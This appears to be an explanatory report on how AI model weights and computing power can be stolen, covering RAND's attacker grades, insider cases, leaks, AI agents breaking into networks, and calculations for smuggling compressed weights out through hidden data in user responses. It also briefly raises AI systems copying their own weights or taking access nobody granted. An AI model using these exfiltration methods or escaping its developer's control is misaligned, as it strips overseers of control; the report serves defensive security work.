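# Theft of AI models and computing power: how model weights and compute can be stolen or taken without permission

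## What model weights and computing power are, and what it means to steal them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) own two things that outsiders have reason to steal: trained models and computing power. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Computing power comes from the specialised chips and servers that train and run models. A thief can copy the weights, collect the model's answers to build an imitation, or use the owner's machines at the owner's expense. The thief may be an AI system instead of a person, because some AI systems can now operate computers with little supervision.

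### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is a number that expresses the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, a program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and automatically adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance.

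The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary* follows a 2023 executive order in defining weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. It distinguishes several types, including weights from the first, general stage of training, from checkpoints along the way, and from later, specialised versions. A developer may therefore have several files worth stealing for what customers know as one product.

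The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this far cheaper stage, and more fine-tuning can undo that tendency.

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, which perform many calculations in parallel. In AI, "compute" means this kind of processing power, in practice mostly AI chips and the servers that hold them.

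Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. An inference server is a machine that loads the weights into memory and breaks the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three words make about four tokens). It then passes the tokens through the network's layers to compute the next token, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Most customers of the leading companies never receive the weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer runs the model on its own servers and sends back only the output. By contrast, developers of open-weight models let anyone download the "brain" of the model and the code for running it, as Fortune (2025) explained in an article on the French developer Mistral. Only some open-weight models are open source, since their developers often keep the training code and data private.

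The difference matters because an API lets the developer keep control of the model. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer.

### How large the files are

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (the numbers it has learned, nearly all of them weights) multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. *Kimi-K2* (2025), an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters. They take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, or about 1 terabyte at 8 bits each, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

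Its successor Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the size of a copy at 16 bits per parameter as about 5.56 terabytes. The version Moonshot published takes up only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Such savings come from quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, usually with a small loss of quality, and so leaves a thief with less data to copy.

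Training also produces a lot of data that a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need. Kimi K3's developer had to manage tens of terabytes of it during training, including the intermediate results of each layer and the corrections that the training program was about to apply to the weights.

According to the same explainer, just over 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the 16-bit weights, while training would take a thousand or more. The compressed version would fit on about 20, not counting the memory needed for users' requests. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but these change from token to token, so the servers must keep all the parameters readily available. Most private individuals couldn't afford 20 such chips, but a medium-sized company could buy or rent them, and a government certainly could.

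### Why weights are a special target

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused on the weights alone in its study of how to protect frontier models (those at or beyond the most advanced of their time). It did so mainly because the weights combine everything expensive about a model: the compute, the training data and the improvements in method that went into the training. A competitor would have to gather all of these to reproduce the weights, but a thief with a copy needs only enough compute for inference and the model's architecture, which is the design of the network before training begins. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees have to know it. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

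RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a trained model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words.

Training has since become more expensive. In a 2024 study, the research group Epoch AI estimated the costs of 45 frontier models and found that they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the group's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates have wide margins of error and cover only the chips and energy for the final run. At the three companies for which Epoch AI could make the comparison, including the Chinese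 developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run made up less than half of spending on research compute, and the rest went to other work such as experiments. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids paying for both the final run and that other work, but the weights don't provide the know-how to build the next model.

Theft of model weights raises safety concerns as well as financial ones. A closed model has safeguards, some trained into the weights and others in separate software that screens requests and answers. Someone who steals only the weights doesn't get that software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people who hold the weights of open models can remove the trained-in refusals by fine-tuning, and says stolen models are likely to carry similar risks. It also notes that thieves, unlike legitimate developers, have no reputation or customers to protect and no regulator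 to satisfy. Stolen weights may also help an attacker target other models, since the attacker can study them at leisure for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

The owner also cannot undo a leak. A hosting site can take the files down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The company can only train a different model, while the old one stays in circulation and still works, unlike a stolen password that has been changed.

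All this applies most strongly to a model that is well ahead of what anyone can download for free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year. If a comparable free model comes out a few months after a theft, the thief has gained little more than those months, unless the stolen model has some particular ability that the open ones lack. RAND likewise says that securing individual copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

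### Two early leaks

According to RAND's 2024 report, the weights of a leading model had already leaked beyond recovery once, and perhaps twice. RAND cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral.

In February 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly with one another. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest would take up about 130 gigabytes, which is small enough to download over a home internet connection. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available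 to the public. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, cited Vice magazine's judgement that no big technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public before.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), told the company in a letter that the outcome had been predictable. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered offering access through an API instead. They also doubted whether "leak" was the right word, given that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

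The Mistral case followed in January 2024. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to VentureBeat. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found that the model came close to GPT-4 on at least one test, and some guessed from the name that it was a quantised Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and distributed fairly openly to selected customers. Mensch left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that they be taken down.

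In both cases the developer had already given the files to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into its network. The cases show how fast weights spread once they leave the developer's control, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a developer can guard weights it has not shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

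### Four kinds of theft

The word "theft" fits some of the cases in this report only loosely, because someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, and the owner may never notice. Using a chip without permission does deprive the owner of it for as long as the job runs.

RAND studied the theft of the weights themselves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-resourced nation-state operations. RAND sorts them into five grades. Employees, contractors and customers with legitimate access can also be thieves, as the Mistral case showed.

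A rival, usually another AI company, can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This produces a new set of weights with some of the original model's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the dispute is over permission. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

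A thief steals compute by using stolen login details or a badly secured server to run AI models, or anything else that needs powerful chips, while the victim pays. The thief need not be interested in the model's secrets. Security researchers call the AI version LLMjacking, after "large language model", and most of the people who do it are criminals. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who automated this with an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself. The agent takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

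That agent did what its makers wanted, so they are responsible for its thefts. The remaining possibility is that an AI system takes access or computing power that nobody gave it, or copies its own weights to another machine, which its developer or user may not have intended. NTIA described the evasion of human control, including through self-replication, as an "as-yet speculative" risk because it judged that the AI agents of the time could not handle complex, open-ended tasks. By the end of August 2026, CBS News was covering a break-in by AI models in *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026). Unauthorised access of that sort is easier than creating a working copy, for which a model would have to get its own weights out of the developer's systems and then find enough chips to run them.

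## How attackers reach the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to let some people and machines use them. Researchers experiment on the model, inference servers load it and engineers maintain the servers, so a thief can start from any of these people or machines. RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for studying these routes. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six information-security specialists in government and six in industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

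RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors from the interviews and published cases. These are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights or help copy them. Nearly all have worked against real systems. The list also includes a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some new AI-related ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

### Five grades of attacker

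RAND grades attackers' operations from operational capacity (OC) 1 to 5, based on the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Attackers at each grade can do everything that those at lower grades can.

| Grade | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
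| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the company |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
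| OC5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The same powers, plus access built up over decades |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Insiders don't fit this scale well. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defenses only partly overlap.

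### What a feasibility score means

RAND gave each method a score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The scores are for a single operation against an ordinary technology company that has only widely available security. Attacks on a developer that has invested heavily in security should succeed less often than the scores suggest.

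An attack counts as successful here if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, though several steps may remain. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to attack. Soldiers can easily seize a data centre, as they did across Myanmar during the 2021 coup, yet military takeover scores only 2 even at OC5. RAND notes that such an attack on another country would be enormously costly and probably provoke retaliation.

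A low score can still mean a high risk if many attackers try. If ten groups each have an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

Amateurs score at most 3, which they reach with three methods: attacking software that the victim has not updated, deceiving employees, and using exposed passwords or keys. OC5 operations score the full 5 on 20 of the 38 methods. RAND counts eight methods in its text that only OC4 or OC5 attackers could feasibly use, though its table of scores shows nine. These methods include planting agents among job applicants and breaking in with armed force.

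The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND overruled experts only where known cases contradicted them, for instance if an expert called a method infeasible for a group that had already used it.

### Nine categories of attack

Many intrusions begin with a software flaw that lets the attacker run unauthorised code on the victim's machine. In the Operation Triangulation campaign, attackers spied on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky using four zero-days, which are flaws not yet known to the maker or the wider security community. A zero-day sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million. In an earlier RAND study, the estimated median time before an outsider discovers the same flaw was five years. Finding and using a zero-day scores 1 for amateurs, 2 at OC2 and 4 at OC3.

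An attacker with an employee's login details can get in without exploiting a software flaw. RAND's second category covers the theft and misuse of such credentials. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by sending its staff targeted, deceptive messages (spearphishing) and tricking them into approving the extra login step that was supposed to prevent such break-ins. A more ambitious attacker undermines the system that checks the credentials. The SolarWinds attackers, who reached many companies and US government departments through one software supplier, forged the digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepts as proof that a user has logged in.

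Attackers can sometimes bypass the security system. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, which is enough space for six uncompressed copies of Kimi K3. The data included passwords and keys, and it was exposed because an access token gave permission to more files than intended.

AI companies also have their own weaknesses, because much of their software is new and hastily built. Flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and use the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. RAND also includes copying a model from its answers in this category.

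Two further categories of attack go beyond ordinary hacking. One covers unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as wiretapping or breaking into a computer that has no internet connection. The CIA once analysed an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked up its sounds with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The other category covers physical access. Thieves posing as night cleaners installed devices that record keystrokes on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a device costs about $180.

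Attackers can also get in through a supplier. Thieves stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target by first breaking into its heating and air conditioning contractor, then using that company's access to Target's network. RAND's last category, human intelligence, covers people whom an attacker bribes, threatens, persuades or plants. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to American policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

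### From a stolen password to the weight files

Thieves usually combine several methods. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. The attackers used the flaw to record the employee's keystrokes and get a password that opened sensitive company material.

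A theft from an AI developer might begin when a crime syndicate tricks an engineer into entering a password on a fake login page. If the company protects its accounts only with codes or approval prompts, the syndicate may also trick the engineer into sharing a code or approving the login. Physical security keys are much harder to get past this way. Once logged in, the syndicate can do whatever the engineer can do, which at a well-run company doesn't include copying the weights.

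The attacker therefore looks for a more powerful account. Experts told RAND that even carefully protected companies may give some engineering, legal or compliance staff emergency access to material such as all the encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned about this "break glass" access because it bypasses many other defences and some of the people who have it know little about technology.

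The syndicate might also find a copy of the weights that the security team has forgotten or never knew about, such as a checkpoint left over from training, a backup, or a file a researcher meant to delete. If the copy is encrypted, the syndicate also has to find the key. It then has to move a very large file out of the company without anyone noticing.

At OC3, deceiving employees and expanding access both score 5, while finding a less secure copy scores 3. Multiplying these chances wouldn't give the odds of the whole theft, because RAND's estimate for each method already accounts for whether the attacker could complete the steps required before it. The scores do suggest that an ordinary company is likely to fail to stop an attacker at the first two steps. A developer gains more by limiting the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them than by relying on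 employees never to fall for a fake message.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about states. Their opinions varied far more on physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, spies and unusual access to networks, which fewer attackers use and academics seldom study.

Side-channel attacks drew particularly varied answers. An attacker using one infers secrets from a machine's power use, sound, radio emissions or other by-products. The secret can be an encryption key only a few dozen bytes long, which the attacker can use to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained by other means. Many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because side channels carry little data and the weights are large. RAND scores side channels at 1 up to OC3, 2 at OC4 and 3 at OC5.

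The experts were also divided on whether an attacker could have many zero-days at once. A company can survive one or two of these unknown flaws by layering several defences, but an attacker with 50 may have a flaw for each defence. RAND considers this realistic for states. Chinese law, for example, requires people who discover such flaws to tell the government before the maker. The scores rise from 2 at OC3 to 4 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

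Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Their views on extracting the weights themselves from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

RAND thinks its scores may be too low overall. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew about had stayed secret, so these had never been publicly linked to states. Outsiders cannot check this, so they must take the scores for OC4 and OC5 more on trust than those for criminals, whose attacks leave a long public record.

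### Insiders

The experts did agree that insiders are a serious risk. Bribery and extortion each score 1 at OC1 and OC2 but 4 at OC3, a bigger jump than for any other method. Planting a candidate in the company scores 1 at OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5, because a state can train agents for years before deciding which company they should join.

Recruiting an employee is easier than most people imagine. A spy doesn't have to reveal which country or company they work for, and can invent a purpose that suits the employee's beliefs. The spy might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that the stolen documents will help slow it down, or tell one who wants more openness that they will be made public. An employee who reports the approach can then tell investigators little about who was behind it. A spy can also ask for something that seems harmless, such as a single file, and then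 threaten to expose the employee for supplying it.

Many insiders mean no harm, but an engineer who leaves a password in shared code or makes an extra copy of a checkpoint can do as much damage as a spy. RAND counts such mistakes under other categories.

The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than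 two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to a personal computer.

US authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury found the engineer guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A federal judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secrets conviction, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

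In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds. Ding is appealing against the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The 2,000 pages of documents that Ding copied would come to a few megabytes as plain text, hundreds of thousands of times less than even the compressed version of Kimi K3. His success in copying them over 11 months is therefore weak evidence about whether an employee could take a model's weights unnoticed. It does show that a disorganised thief can get away with valuable know-how, at least for a time. In a follow-up study of how developers can protect their methods, RAND listed 44 attack vectors and judged such knowledge harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across many people and places.

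An insider could also collect such knowledge without touching a computer, for example by hiding a recorder in a meeting room. The recorder could pick up plans or technical discussions that might help a thief later, though it couldn't copy the weights.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In late October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Former members of DOGE, the US government's now-defunct cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Washington Post.

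Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited amount of information in its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said that the researchers had not reached the model weights, the source code or users' conversations with Claude, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Anthropic added that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

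Cathedral sells security, so it has a reason to make the break-in sound alarming, and Anthropic has a reason to play it down. Neither disputes that the agents got in through suppliers' software, a route that RAND scores at 4 for OC3 attackers. Internal messages could help a thief choose which employees to deceive and make fake requests more convincing. The thief would still need to take further steps to reach the weights, and nobody has shown that Cathedral's agents could have done so.

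Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone. Even a developer that guards its weights closely can have dozens of suppliers whose software it cannot inspect.

### What AI agents do to the scale

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI agents can break into a network on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

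Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models had no human help and found routes that the institute hadn't planned.

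Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the model's median run cost $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake initially gave the models more access than the institute had intended. A frontier developer has staff who look for intruders, and an agent that tries many routes in a few hours may be easy to notice. The test therefore shows that the models can find and exploit weaknesses in a well-protected network, but not whether they could do so without being caught.

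Even so, the result fits poorly with a scale that ties skill to budget. RAND's OC1 attacker has limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000, which would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. RAND gave such an attacker at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day. In 2024 it marked seven methods as likely to change very quickly: deceiving employees, cracking passwords, and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark exploiting zero-days or moving from one stolen account to wider access, and AI agents have since improved a great deal at both.

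Tests by other organisations support this, with some limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured whether models could find zero-days in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, the most difficult level.

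The consulting firm Booz Allen tested a stage of attack between stealing a password and reaching the weights. When it gave Claude Mythos a stolen employee credential, the model gained administrator control on every attempt, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm also found that adding inexpensive software to a weaker model could upset its ranking of which models were most dangerous. Keeping the strongest models away from attackers may therefore help less than the ranking implied.

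Someone using a public model still has to get past its safeguards. OpenAI says that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards don't apply to a thief who already has a model's weights, and they will matter less if open-weight models catch up.

Better-funded attackers still have a large advantage. At the median price, an OC4 budget of $10 million would pay for almost 60,000 runs, and a state can combine these with the work of its own experts. States also have resources that software cannot provide, such as agents inside a company, people who can enter a building, and the power to intercept communications. RAND's grades remain useful for those methods. But for attacks that need only a computer, developers can no longer assume that an attacker with $1,000 has only an amateur's skills.

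## Getting the weights out unnoticed, and how defenders slow it

An attacker who has broken into an inference server and can read the weights still has to copy them to a machine elsewhere. Emails or source code can leave a company in seconds, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, that their size might make weights much easier to protect than most secrets.

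An inference server also does very predictable work. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that it mostly multiplies matrices and sends out text, so the defender knows what normal traffic looks like. The attacker's main advantage is that the developer can't close the connection without cutting off customers, who send an enormous number of requests.

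The speed of the theft therefore matters a great deal. If 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before anyone can react. A theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff a chance to find and stop it. If it takes years, free models may have caught up with the stolen model before the thief has all the weights.

### How long a theft would take

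Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, devised a simple formula for estimating this. They assume that the attacker already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't walk in and copy them to a USB drive. The server has only as much bandwidth as its users need, and the defender checks that all outgoing traffic looks like ordinary answers. The attacker therefore opens a large number of fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that these accounts receive. The theft takes T days:

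T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

The attacker fails if the defender notices before the copy is complete, so the chance of success is (1 − p)^T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a service that sends only text |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights in bits | 2.88 × 10¹³ |
| c | Fraction of that size left after compression | 1 (uncompressed) or 1/32 |
| E | Bits the service sends each user per day | 240,000 |
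| N | Accounts the attacker controls | 200,000 |
| s | Share of the output that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |
| p | Chance per day that the defender notices | 0.001 |

M is calculated for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, roughly what Brown and colleagues assume for GPT-4. E is ten pages of 500 words each, with six characters per word (including the space) and eight bits per character. N is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, the most that Brown and colleagues think an attacker could control without arousing obvious suspicion.

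With these values, the attacker extracts 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. The uncompressed weights would take 2.88 × 10¹³ / (4.8 × 10⁹) = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The chance of going unnoticed for that long is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. If the attacker first compresses the weights 32-fold, the theft takes about 188 days and has an 83 percent chance of going unnoticed.

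Pictures, sound and video contain far more data than text, so a service that sends them gives the attacker much more room. The same formula gives these results:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2% success) | 188 days (83%) |
| The text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (over 99%) |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days (99%) | 4.5 hours (over 99%) |
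| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours (over 99%) | 7 minutes (over 99%) |

Compression matters most for the text-only service. If the service also produces one image per user per day, the attacker would probably succeed even without compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech, so that the connection out of the language model's servers only has to carry text.

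The results depend heavily on guesses about the attacker and defender. If the defender had a 1 percent chance of noticing each day instead of 0.1 percent, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15 percent of the time. If the attacker could run only 2,000 accounts, stealing even the compressed weights would take 51 years. The formula also keeps p the same no matter how much data the attacker sends, although heavier traffic should be easier to notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which makes the very short times in the table look too favourable to the attacker.

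The assumption about text, though, already looks low for people who use AI agents. For *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) surveyed about 20 colleagues in AI safety about their usage and estimated that such a team receives about 5 gigabytes a week from models. That is about 36 megabytes per person per day, which is more than 1,000 times what Brown and colleagues assume for text and close to their figure for users who receive speech. An attacker with many accounts like that could get the weights out much faster, but 200,000 of them would be expensive to run and hard to hide.

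### How far the weights can shrink

Quantised models have to work quickly in their compressed form, which limits how far developers can shrink them. A thief only needs to get the file out and can spend time and money repairing it afterwards. To test how much difference this makes, Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the closest matches from a small shared table, rebuilt the model from the table, and then trained it a little more to repair the damage.

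Their best result was for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25 percent. After they compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired it, it scored 54.9. The repair consisted of training on 1 billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent of the original training amount. Random weights given the same training scored only 25.6, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. When compressed to this size with AQLM, an existing method designed for fast use, the model did no better than guessing.

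The test score understates the damage. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text. The average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so the compressed model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

The paper describes 1.15 bits per parameter as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 14-fold compression, the text-only theft would take about 430 days and succeed 65 percent of the time. The 32-fold compression used in the time estimates would leave 0.5 bits per parameter. The lowest level tested on Qwen2-1.5B was 0.58 bits, where the score fell to 48.4.

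The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell more, from 70.5 to 65.5 at 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5 at 1.5 bits. AQLM did just as well at 3 bits. The researchers used only 50 million tokens to repair this model, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, so more training might have recovered some of the loss.

They also suggest that a thief might be able to compress the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base this only on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, because they didn't have the computing resources to test fully whether the rebuilt model still worked. By the same measure, larger models were generally easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal. But the largest model whose answers they tested was more than 250 times smaller than the one in their theft calculation.

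Compression also helps a thief less if the developer has already quantised the model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. A 1.8-trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take 1,500 days to steal in the text-only case, and compressing it to 1.15 bits would make the theft only 3.5 times faster. The thief would also have to compress the model on the victim's machines. Brown and colleagues don't account for the resources this would take, and they note that the defender might detect it.

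Even so, a developer can't assume that a thief must move the full file. A 14-fold reduction in its size would shorten a two-week theft to one day.

### Upload limits

An upload limit caps how much data may leave a server or facility in a given time. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and only 100 gigabytes can leave per day, even an attacker who controls every server needs ten days to get it out. The limit works even if the defender doesn't recognise the attack. Rinberg estimates that it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a low-capacity cable, so it is easy to check that it works.

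The limit has to leave enough room for customers' answers. Greenblatt argued that these answers might not add up to much data compared with the size of a developer's best model. A developer that expected to generate far more text with a model than it trained the model on would usually do better to spend more on training. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens a model generates over its lifetime might be roughly similar to its number of parameters, but was very unsure about this. The argument is weaker for cheaper models, which developers build to produce huge amounts of text.

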